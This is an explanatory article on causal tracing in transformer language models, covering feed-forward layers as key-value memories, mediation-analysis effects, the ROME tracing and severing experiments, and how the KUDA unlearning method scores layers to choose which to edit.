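# Causal tracing for locating the feed-forward layers that store facts, and choosing which layers to unlearn

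## What does it mean for a feed-forward layer to store a fact?

Causal tracing identifies which internal parts of a language model matter when it completes a factual sentence. Researchers damage the input, restore one internal signal at a time, and measure how much each restoration helps the model recover the right answer. The method is also used in unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tracing scores to choose which layers to change, on the view that certain layers store the model's facts. "Store" can mean several things, and the case for changing those layers depends on which one is meant.

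### From tokens to hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT-type model reliably predicts "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) represents such a fact as a triple of subject (Space Needle), relation (located in) and object (Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model must predict the object.

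Models of this kind are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at one token position is called the hidden state. Every layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each part adds its output to the hidden state:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the feed-forward output. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so the hidden state after the last layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this sum at the final token position.

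Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, and in GPT-type models it draws only on the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP) takes the vector at one position and returns a vector for that same position, without access to other positions. Recalling a fact about a person whose name spans two tokens therefore requires both parts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The feed-forward layer at that position combines the two into a feature for the person, then retrieves what the weights associate with that feature, such as "plays basketball". The example puts combination and recall in one layer for simplicity, but real models can spread them over many layers.

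### Keys and values

The classic feed-forward layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them:

k = σ(W_in x)

m = W_out k

The input x is the hidden state after attention has added its part, rescaled to a standard size. The function σ is typically ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The first matrix, W_in, expands x into a longer vector k, often four times as long, and the output matrix W_out maps k back to the original length. Written out column by column, the second step is a weighted sum:

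m = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the i-th column of W_out. The columns are fixed after training, and the input only determines how much of each one the layer adds. Interpretability researchers still start from this sum, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Researchers interpret this arithmetic in two ways, and the words "key" and "value" mean different things in each. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats each row of W_in as a key and the matching column of W_out as its value, so a layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096 small memories. Meng and colleagues call the whole vector k the key and the whole output m the value, and treat W_out as a single linear associative memory. Fang and colleagues follow this second usage.

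A single matrix can hold many pairs at once. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. The best W_out in the least-squares sense is then V K⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. If the keys happen to have length one and stand at right angles to each other, this reduces to

W_out = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

and multiplying by k₁ returns exactly v₁, because all the other terms vanish. Real keys overlap. Each lookup then picks up a little of the neighbouring memories, and any change to one pair leaks into others with similar keys. On this reading there is no separate cell that one could wipe to delete "Seattle".

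Most current models use a gated variant with three matrices, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*:

m = W_out [Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. Llama-type models call the output matrix W_down. Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same. The gated version still predicted held-out text better than the ReLU version, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *Prox* (2026) describes this as the most widely adopted gated form, used in models including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral.

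Fang and colleagues extend the key-value interpretation to gated layers by treating W_gate and W_up together as the step that forms the key. This works algebraically because the output is still a weighted sum of columns of W_out. However, the weights in that sum can be negative, which they never are with ReLU, so a gated layer can subtract a value as well as add it. Evidence about individual memories in ReLU models therefore may not apply unchanged to gated models.

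### The original evidence

That evidence came from Geva and colleagues, who pointed out that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters and that hardly anyone had studied what they do. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 10 keys from each layer, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each of the 160 keys most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in the fragments and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responded to fragments ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, patterns based on topic or meaning dominated. One key in layer 13 responded to fragments that ended partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

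The results for the values were weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of next tokens, then compared the top token with the one that followed the text fragment that most strongly activated the matching key. Agreement was close to zero up to layer 10 and then rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%). A single memory also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its memories.

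The study supports the view that feed-forward layers detect patterns and push the prediction towards likely next words. It did not test facts such as the location of the Space Needle, or change anything inside the model to see whether an answer would disappear.

### Three claims that go by one name

When someone says that layer 6 stores a fact, they may be making any of these claims:

- **Recall:** the activation of that layer matters when the model produces the fact.
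- **Storage:** the weights of that layer hold the fact.
- **Control:** changing those weights is the best way to alter the fact.

Causal tracing intervenes on activations, so it directly tests which modules take part in recalling a fact. Meng and colleagues then ran a separate experiment on the weights to study how the model stores facts.

A feed-forward layer can be necessary for recalling facts that are stored elsewhere. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented subjects, with up to 16 relations each and randomly assigned answers. After training, each subject's vector contained all of its answers, superimposed, and the feed-forward layer selected the one that matched the relation. To test this, the researchers froze the trained model and wrote a new set of random facts into new subject vectors.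 The unchanged feed-forward layer returned many of the new answers correctly. In that model, intervening on the layer's output would show that the layer is necessary for recall, even though the facts are stored in the subject vectors.

A model can also store facts in its attention and feed-forward weights instead of its subject vectors. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the subject vectors at random values, the model could still memorise every fact using those weights, though it needed wider vectors (512 numbers instead of 128 for 16 relations). In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built feed-forward layers to hold a given table of facts. This is a very clear case of storage, because swapping one such layer for another inside a one-layer transformer made the model output the new table's facts, while its loss on unrelated tokens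 rose by only about 3%.

These are toy models, and it is less clear which arrangement large models use. In five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, Ravfogel and colleagues could read a subject's attributes from its hidden state with a linear map. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Some of the information is therefore present from the start, and more becomes readable in later layers, which fits the idea that middle layers add facts. But this part of the work is only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) also lists a rival hypothesis that attention matters more than feed-forward layers for storing knowledge.

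Successfully editing a layer to change a fact can be almost no evidence that the layer stores the fact. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), where an earlier method had located truthfulness, and searched for the best possible edit to them. It worked about as well as tuning the model without restricting the change to those heads. The best edit to 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well, and of 24 single heads drawn at random, 5 were enough on their own. The experiment tested truthfulness and attention heads, not facts and feed-forward layers, so it leaves open where facts are stored.

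To show that a layer controls a fact, we have to compare it with other layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit at one layer does not show that the layer was necessary, or that no other layer would have worked better.

### Unlearning and model editing

Unlearning starts from a model trained on a dataset D. The forget set D_f is the part of D whose influence should go, and the retain set D_r is everything else. The ideal result is the retrained model, the one that training on D_r alone would have produced. Fang and colleagues state the goal as a condition on the unlearned model M′ and the retrained model M_re:

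M′(y | x) ≈ M_re(y | x) for every pair (x, y) in D

In words, the two should give the same probabilities on the forgotten data as well as on the retained data.

This is stricter than it may look, because a retrained model still answers questions about what was removed. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) uses a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, for which a retrained reference model is available. That model had never seen the removed authors, yet its answers about them scored 0.408 for word overlap with the true answers, compared with 0.976 for authors it had seen. Its guesses share some words with the true answers, so an unlearning method that pushes the overlap to zero has gone further than retraining would.

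Nobody can run the comparison for large commercial models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining costs too much and that outside auditors have no access to the data. In practice, the looser goal is that the model should no longer reproduce the forget set and should otherwise stay as it was. The retain set is also only a stand-in for the rest of the training data. When Fang and colleagues remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, their retain set is text from Wikipedia, a tiny part of what the model learned from.

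Unlike unlearning, model editing specifies the new answer in advance, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. An edit succeeds if the model gives that answer and its unrelated answers don't change. In *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an edited model must output the new answer y* on the targeted questions, whereas an unlearned model must output something other than the old answer y. The paper then uses editing to unlearn by making y* a refusal such as "I don't know".

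Hossain and Kagal tried three replacement answers for a question about an invented author's books: the word "dummy", a false title, and a polite evasion that recommended *Pride and Prejudice*. All three change the reply, but they may not remove the knowledge. Hossain and Kagal cite earlier tests in which edited-out facts could still be recovered from the hidden states and by rephrasing the question. A refusal also fails to meet the formal target of matching a model retrained without the data, since that model would presumably have guessed.

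### Why change a few layers and not all of them

Updating every weight takes a lot of compute and tends to damage the rest of the model. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. In Hossain and Kagal's comparison, it reduced word overlap to about 0.002 on the forgotten authors and 0.000 on the retained authors, and the model stopped giving usable answers about either group.

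Fang and colleagues argue for a narrower intervention that changes only the output matrices of selected feed-forward layers, where they say a key retrieves its associated knowledge. They leave attention alone because it gathers context, which the model needs for all text. By Geva and colleagues' parameter counts for the classic design, the output matrix makes up a third of a layer's weights, so changing it in 3 of 32 layers affects about 3% of the weights across all 32.

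Restricting which weights are updated does not by itself guarantee that a model keeps the knowledge it should retain. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, rewrites only a feed-forward output matrix. When Hossain and Kagal used it to replace every answer in the forget set with "dummy", overlap on the retained authors fell to 0.089. Gradient difference, which adds a retain-set term to gradient ascent, kept it at 0.466. The training objective and the number of edits clearly matter, as well as the number of weights updated.

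Still, anyone who wants to update only a few layers has to choose which ones. RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles the hidden states of forget-set text, updates three consecutive layers, which its developers chose by trying out candidates. Causal tracing would replace that trial and error with a measurement.

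## How does causal tracing measure a layer's part in recalling a fact?

Causal tracing applies causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the effect of a treatment on an outcome into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that bypasses it. In a language model, the input text is the treatment, the probability of the right answer is the outcome, and any internal activation can be the mediator.

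### From patients to networks

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. Comparing patients with and without the drug gives its total effect, including any effect of the aspirin. The direct effect is the difference that remains when treated patients take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug.

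The indirect effect is harder to isolate, because holding other variables constant cannot stop the drug from acting directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had been given the drug. Any change in their health then comes from the extra aspirin alone.

To write this as a formula, let Y(x, z) be the outcome under treatment x when the mediator has the value z, and let Z(x) be the value that the mediator takes by itself under x. If x is the drug and x* is no drug, then:

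total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

These are the effects for one patient. *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) gives the population version, which replaces each outcome with its average.

The direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin use kept as it would be without the drug, and this patient would take none. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient. Similarly, a component of a language model could be essential to an answer and still show no indirect effect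 if it works only together with other components.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers can run a neural network on the same sentence under any intervention they like. They can therefore measure this kind of indirect effect, which is rarely possible in medicine because researchers would have to test the same patient both with and without the drug.

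Vig and colleagues used this to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. In one example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron or attention head, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set that component to the value it had with "man". Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

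Meng and colleagues adapted this design to facts. Instead of swapping one word for another, they damage the subject of the sentence with random noise. The three examples line up as follows:

| | Drug trial | Gender bias | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (x*) | no drug | "The nurse said that" | prompt with noised subject |
| Treatment (x) | drug | "The man said that" | intact prompt |
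| Mediator (Z) | aspirin taken | one neuron or attention head | one activation, such as a feed-forward output |
| Outcome (Y) | recovery | probability of "he" divided by that of "she" | probability of the right answer |

In all three, the indirect effect is the effect of inserting the mediator's treated value into the baseline condition. In causal tracing, the baseline is the damaged prompt, so the inserted value comes from the intact prompt. Meng and colleagues also measure effects as differences in probability, not proportional changes.

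### The three runs

Meng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. For the clean run, feed the prompt to the model. Save the hidden state, the attention output and the feed-forward output at every token position and layer, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. For the corrupted run, convert the prompt into vectors as usual, then add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. Leave the other words alone. Let the model compute everything else normally, and record the new probability of "Seattle", which is usually much lower.
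3. For the restored run, start again from the noised vectors. At one chosen position and layer, overwrite the activation with the value saved in the clean run. Let all later computation proceed without further interference, and record the probability once more.

Causal tracing repeats the third step for each position and layer of interest. If restoring one activation brings back much of the lost probability, that activation carries information that helps the model recover the answer even though the subject is still damaged.

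Stanford NLP's *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, which reproduces the method in code, shows a clean run on this prompt. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.976, and the runner-up, "Bellev" (the start of "Bellevue"), has 0.003. This is a convenient example because the probability of "Seattle" has a lot of room to fall.

What a restored run measures depends on the kind of activation. Restoring the hidden state after layer l repairs the work of every layer up to l at that position, whereas restoring a feed-forward output repairs only a single addition. If asterisks mark values from the corrupted run, the hidden state after the restoration is

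h*(l−1) + a*(l) + m(l)

where only the feed-forward output m(l) is clean. Compared with the corrupted run, the hidden state has shifted by m(l) − m*(l). Later layers respond to this shift, and attention can carry it on to the final token.

Fang and colleagues trace the attention and feed-forward modules separately because a score for a whole layer mixes their effects. A layer could score highly because of its attention, which they want to leave unchanged.

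Two results follow from the architecture, so an implementation of causal tracing that doesn't reproduce both has a bug. Restoring the last layer's hidden state at the last token always brings back the full clean probability, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Restoring anything at a position before the subject has no effect, because in a GPT-type model those positions cannot receive information from the noised words after them.

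The procedure requires a lot of computation. GPT-2 XL, the main model that Meng and colleagues studied, has 48 layers, so restoring the feed-forward output at each position and layer takes 6 × 48 = 288 runs for a six-token prompt. With ten noise samples per prompt and 1,000 prompts, the total is about 2.9 million runs, though many of them can run in parallel. Fang and colleagues needed between 1 hour 50 minutes and almost 3 hours to trace each of their five models on two L40 graphics processors, while one pass of unlearning updates took 6 to 12 minutes. They therefore trace each model once and reuse the scores for every unlearning task.

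### Choosing the facts and the noise

Causal tracing only makes sense for facts the model can recall, because otherwise there is no correct answer for the noise to disrupt. Meng and colleagues started from facts and sentence templates in CounterFact, a dataset they built for testing model editing. They let GPT-2 XL continue each text by always choosing the most probable next token, and kept the cases where it named the correct object before any other capitalised word. The prompt is everything up to that object. They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random.

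This is a fairly generous test of factual recall. Across the 1,000 prompts, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0%, far below the 97.6% for "Seattle" in the Stanford example. The most probable token can still have a low probability, especially when the sentence could continue in many ways.

Meng and colleagues add noise to every number in the subject's vectors. They draw it from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), measured over a body of text. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the noise has about nine times the variance of the original values and accounts for roughly 90% of the variance in a noised vector. This hides most of the information about the subject's identity, but not all of it.

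Some samples of noise damage the subject less than others, so Meng and colleagues use ten samples per prompt to even out the differences. On average, the noise reduces the probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%.

The intact words "is in downtown" suggest a large American city even when the model can't identify the landmark, so the remaining 8.47% doesn't necessarily mean the noise was too weak. Causal tracing subtracts this probability from the answer's probability in every restored run, so a module's measured effect excludes what the rest of the sentence already contributes.

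Weaker noise lowers the probability of the correct answer too little to trace its recovery. Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, a third of their usual setting, made the total effect very small and the contributions of individual activations hard to detect. In an invented example, weak noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.80 to 0.77, so a module that restores half of the loss raises the probability by only 0.015. If results vary by 0.02 from one noise sample to the next, ten samples will not reliably distinguish that module from one that has no effect.

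The right amount of noise also depends on the model, because the scale of embeddings varies between models. Meng and colleagues therefore set it to 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX, two larger models. Other ways of damaging the input can also change the results, which affects how far the scores can be trusted.

### Total effect and indirect effect

The three runs give three probabilities for the correct answer: P_clean, P_corrupted and P_restored. The last of these depends on the token position i and layer l of the restored activation. Meng and colleagues define the total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) as differences:

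TE = P_clean − P_corrupted

IE(i, l) = P_restored(i, l) − P_corrupted

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring the output of one feed-forward layer at "Needle", the last token of the subject, brings it back to 0.45. Then:

TE = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

IE = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35

This one restoration recovers half of what the noise destroyed.

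Indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, so an indirect effect of half the total doesn't show that the layer holds half of the fact and other layers share the rest. Restoring the hidden state after layer 15 and restoring it after layer 16 might each give an effect of 0.35, because both vectors carry much of the same information. The effects of all layers could easily add up to more than the total of 0.70. When modules only work in combination, as with the drug and the aspirin, their separate effects can add up to much less than the total.

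An indirect effect can also be negative. In that case, restoring the clean activation makes the right answer less likely, presumably because it fits badly with the damaged activations around it.

Meng and colleagues found direct effects noisy and uninformative, so all the scores that researchers use to choose layers come from the indirect effect.

A single fact says little about where a model generally does its recall, so the next step is to average. The average total effect over the 1,000 prompts was 18.6 percentage points. For the average indirect effect (AIE), prompts of different lengths need a common set of positions. Meng and colleagues group tokens by their role in the sentence, such as the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt. With N prompts, the score for role r and layer l is:

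AIE(r, l) = (1/N) × [IE₁(r, l) + IE₂(r, l) + … + IE_N(r, l)]

The result is a grid with one number for each combination of role and layer. For example, one number measures how much the feed-forward output of layer 17 matters at the last token of the subject, and another measures how much it matters just before the prediction.

The average indirect effect (AIE) gives more weight to facts that the model is confident about. If one fact has a total effect of 0.70 and another has 0.04, a layer that restores half of the first effect and all of the second has indirect effects of 0.35 and 0.04. The AIE is then 0.195, and almost all of it comes from the first fact. The grid therefore mostly shows how the model recalls the facts it is most confident about, which may not be the ones that someone wants to remove.

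### KUDA's causal effect

KUDA needs one score per layer, not a grid. Fang and colleagues take the same difference between restored and corrupted runs and average it over all prompts and all token positions. They call the result the causal effect (CE). For B prompts of T tokens each, the score of the feed-forward layer in layer l is:

CE(l) = (1/(B × T)) × Σ_b Σ_i [P_restored(b, i, l) − P_corrupted(b)]

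where b runs over the prompts and i over the positions. They calculate a separate score for attention in the same way.

The prompt in the Space Needle example can be shortened to the five words "Space Needle is in downtown", with each word counted as one token. If restoring the feed-forward output has an effect of 0.35 at "Needle" and none at the other four positions, the CE is 0.35/5 = 0.07. For the same measurements, the AIE at the last subject token, "Needle", would be 0.35, so CE and AIE are not on the same scale.

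Dividing by T shrinks all layers' scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged if every prompt has the same length, or if the formula uses one common length for the whole batch. If T is each prompt's own length, short prompts count for more than long ones.

Adding up the positions has more serious consequences, because it can change which layers come out on top. The table shows the indirect effects of three imaginary layers on the five-token prompt:

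| Restored position | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Needle | 0.35 | 0 | 0.07 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| downtown | 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| **CE** | **0.07** | **0.08** | **0.07** |

Layer A has an effect only at the end of the subject's name, where one would expect a model to look up facts about the Space Needle. Layer B has an effect only at the final token, perhaps because it helps turn retrieved information into the word "Seattle". Layer C has a small effect at every token. An AIE grid would make these differences obvious, but the three layers have almost the same CE, and Layer B ranks first.

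Negative effects can also offset positive ones. If Layer A had an effect of −0.10 at both "is" and "in", its CE would fall from 0.07 to 0.03, even though its effect at "Needle" would be unchanged.

Causal tracing changes activations, not weights, so a high CE supports only the claim that a feed-forward layer helps retrieve knowledge. Fang and colleagues also interpret it as a sign that the layer helps store knowledge.

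The KUDA paper says that the corrupted run adds noise to the "input tokens", but not whether this means the whole prompt or only the subject. Fang and colleagues may well noise only the subject, since they present the procedure as the one from Meng and colleagues and use the same 1,000 facts. If they noise the whole prompt, a restored activation has to make up for missing information about the relation as well as the subject. This may not affect the choice of layers much, since Meng and colleagues got substantially the same results when they also noised tokens after the subject.

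It is also unclear how many feed-forward outputs KUDA restores at once. Fang and colleagues write that they replace activations "individually", which suggests one module at one position per run. But Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single feed-forward output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together instead. If KUDA restores one output at a time, its scores may depend on very small differences in probability. If it restores ten together, adjacent layers share nine of their ten restored outputs and will tend to have similar scores. KUDA selects only four layers, and either method makes it harder to tell the best four from their neighbours.

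### Answers with more than one token

Many answers consist of several tokens, but causal tracing usually scores only one. Fang and colleagues record the probability of the first answer token in all three runs. For "Bellevue", this would be "Bellev". Ignoring the remaining tokens loses little information, because a model can complete the word from "Bellev" without using any knowledge of landmarks.

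Measuring the first token is less useful when several answers share it. The list of ten candidates in the Stanford example includes "San", which could be the start of San Francisco or San Diego. If the right answer were San Diego, a restored run that raised the probability of "San" might be moving the model towards the wrong city. The measurement doesn't include the next token, which distinguishes the two cities.

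An even bigger problem arises when the first token has nothing to do with the fact. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post about the limits of the ROME editing method, points out that tracing will not show which layers are decisive for factual knowledge if the scored token is not itself the fact. CounterFact prompts avoid this by stopping right before the object, but the ordinary questions and answers common in unlearning benchmarks have no such stopping point.

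Fang and colleagues use the question "Who did Hermione Granger marry?" to illustrate the behaviour of an unlearned model. A natural answer is "Hermione Granger married Ron Weasley." The first token of that answer is already in the question, so a high probability for it would show only that the model can copy a name.

To trace question-and-answer data, Fang and colleagues select the tokens to noise and the answer token to score. When an answer opens with words that carry little information, they prefill those words, or supply them as part of the input, and start scoring at the first informative token. In the Hermione example, one would prefill "Hermione Granger married" and measure the probability of "Ron".

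This solves the scoring problem, but the prefilled words repeat the subject's name. If the noise in the corrupted run covers only the name in the question, the model can still read the intact copy in the answer. The total effect would then be small regardless of where the model recalls the fact. To avoid this, the noise has to cover every mention of the subject, or the prefilled opening has to leave the name out, for example by starting with "She married".

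## Which feed-forward layers does causal tracing point to?

Meng and colleagues first traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where the scores point to a broad band of feed-forward layers between one quarter and one half of the way through the model. These layers have their effect at the last token of the subject's name. Several newer models show a similar band closer to the input.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

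Meng and colleagues found two places where a single hidden state can restore much of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise removes on average. The "late site" is, unsurprisingly, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The "early site" is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, such as "Needle" in "Space Needle". The strongest hidden state there, after layer 15, had an average indirect effect (AIE) of 8.7 points, almost half of the total effect. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth of 48.

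Meng and colleagues also restored attention and feed-forward outputs separately. At the last subject token, the AIE peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward outputs and only 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention dominated, raising the correct answer's probability at its peak from 8.47% to 16.5%, or about 8 points. Attention therefore had the largest effect overall, and the case for feed-forward layers depends on the results at the last subject token.

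The results behind these averages vary a lot from prompt to prompt. Restoring the best group of feed-forward outputs for each prompt raised the probability to 23.6% on average, not far below the 27.0% of the clean run. No single place does nearly as well on average, because the best place differs between prompts. The 23.6% is also somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of several hundred restorations for each prompt favours results that are high by chance.

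The last subject token isn't always the most important. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive feed-forward outputs were at "Windows", which is enough to identify Microsoft as the manufacturer. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, "Mitsubishi" mattered more than "Electric". In another case, no part of the subject's name stood out, and the model's prediction that a person played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt.

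### The restoration window

Restoring a single feed-forward output had so little effect that Meng and colleagues concluded the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten layers together. For a window centred on layer c, they set the feed-forward outputs of layers c − 4 to c + 5 to their clean values at the same token and plotted the result at layer c. The window is shorter at the ends of the stack, so one centred on layer 0 covers only layers 0 to 5.

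The feed-forward effect peaks at 6.6 points for the window centred on layer 17. This is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22, so layer 17 alone might contribute very little.

Moving the window up one layer, from 17 to 18, removes layer 13 and adds layer 23. Layers 17 and 18 are in both windows, so the change in the score doesn't show which of them matters more. If layer 17 were the only one that mattered, every window centred on layers 12 to 21 would contain it, and the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide. The scores can therefore identify a range of layers, but not which layer within it matters.

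The hidden-state result can't isolate a single layer either, because it comes from restoring a vector that includes the output of every layer up to that point.

### The severing experiment

A third experiment tests whether the early site needs the feed-forward layers. When a clean hidden state is put back at "Needle", the later layers at that position compute their outputs from it. Their feed-forward outputs therefore become cleaner too, and some of the recovery may depend on them. Meng and colleagues tested this by cutting them out of the path:

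1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every feed-forward output at the chosen subject token.
2. Start a restored run by inserting the clean hidden state at that token after layer l.
3. In the layers above l, overwrite the feed-forward outputs at that token with the corrupted values from the first step.
4. Compare the indirect effect with that of an ordinary restored run.

After some higher layer n, the hidden state at that token is then

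h(n) = h_clean(l) + [a(l+1) + … + a(n)] + [m\*(l+1) + … + m\*(n)]

where the attention outputs a can respond to the restored state, but the feed-forward outputs m\* can't.

With the feed-forward layers severed, hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Meng and colleagues place this change at about layer 18. They saw no similar change when they severed attention instead.

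The natural interpretation is that a low-layer hidden state at "Needle" identifies the landmark but doesn't yet contain much information about it. Without working feed-forward layers above, the model can do little with that identity. Higher up, the hidden state already contains the information later computation needs, so the remaining feed-forward layers matter little.

Severing the feed-forward outputs shows that recovery from a low-layer hidden state depends on them, whereas the earlier restoration results show only that they can help bring the answer back. Severing also doesn't need a ten-layer window. But it disables all the higher feed-forward layers together, so it can't rank them. The frozen outputs add whatever the model retrieved for the noised subject, and this interference may account for some of the lost effect.

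### The path from subject to answer

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feed-forward layer takes in a representation of the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. The outputs accumulate in the hidden state, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the path would look like this:

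1. In the lowest layers, attention brings "Space" to the position of "Needle", and the hidden state there comes to represent the landmark.
2. Feed-forward layers in the region of layers 13 to 22 add information about the landmark at the same position.
3. At "downtown", attention extracts the city. Its effect peaks in a window centred on layer 32.
4. The remaining layers turn this into a high probability for "Seattle".

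The second step can't depend on the question, because the position of "Needle" can't receive information from the later words "is in downtown". If the model retrieves the city there, then presumably it also retrieves other properties of the Space Needle, and attention selects the relevant one.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), also led by Geva, helped establish this account. Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced the flow of information by blocking parts of the model instead of restoring them, a technique called knockout. They also checked how many of the words that a model associates with a subject appear in Wikipedia text about it. They concluded that feed-forward layers add information to the subject's representation, and attention then extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

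Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well, citing evidence that changing the order of a transformer's layers makes little difference to its behaviour. If they are right, the peak at layer 17 marks a region of largely interchangeable layers.

### How the peak moves in other models

Meng and colleagues also found the early site in GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers), using the same prompts except those that the larger model would have answered differently. Feed-forward outputs again had large effects at the last subject token, while attention had larger effects than feed-forward outputs at the end of the prompt. The exact layer where the effect peaked varied between models, including between sizes of GPT-2.

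In these models, attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention might play a larger part in storing facts there. They also offered the simpler explanation that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name within a layer or two, which concentrates the effect.

The same ambiguity arises in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models using 100 facts that each model could recall. In the GPT and Llama families, the early feed-forward layers generally had the highest scores at the last subject token. In the Qwen2.5 family, early attention also scored highly. DeepSeek's distilled models broadly followed the pattern of the Qwen or Llama models they started from.

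Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models concentrate factual recall in attention, but their own severing test points the other way. They selected the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated, severed them, and measured how far the AIE fell:

| Model | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
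| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass the severed layer. They may be right, but a layer that can be bypassed so easily isn't essential to the model.

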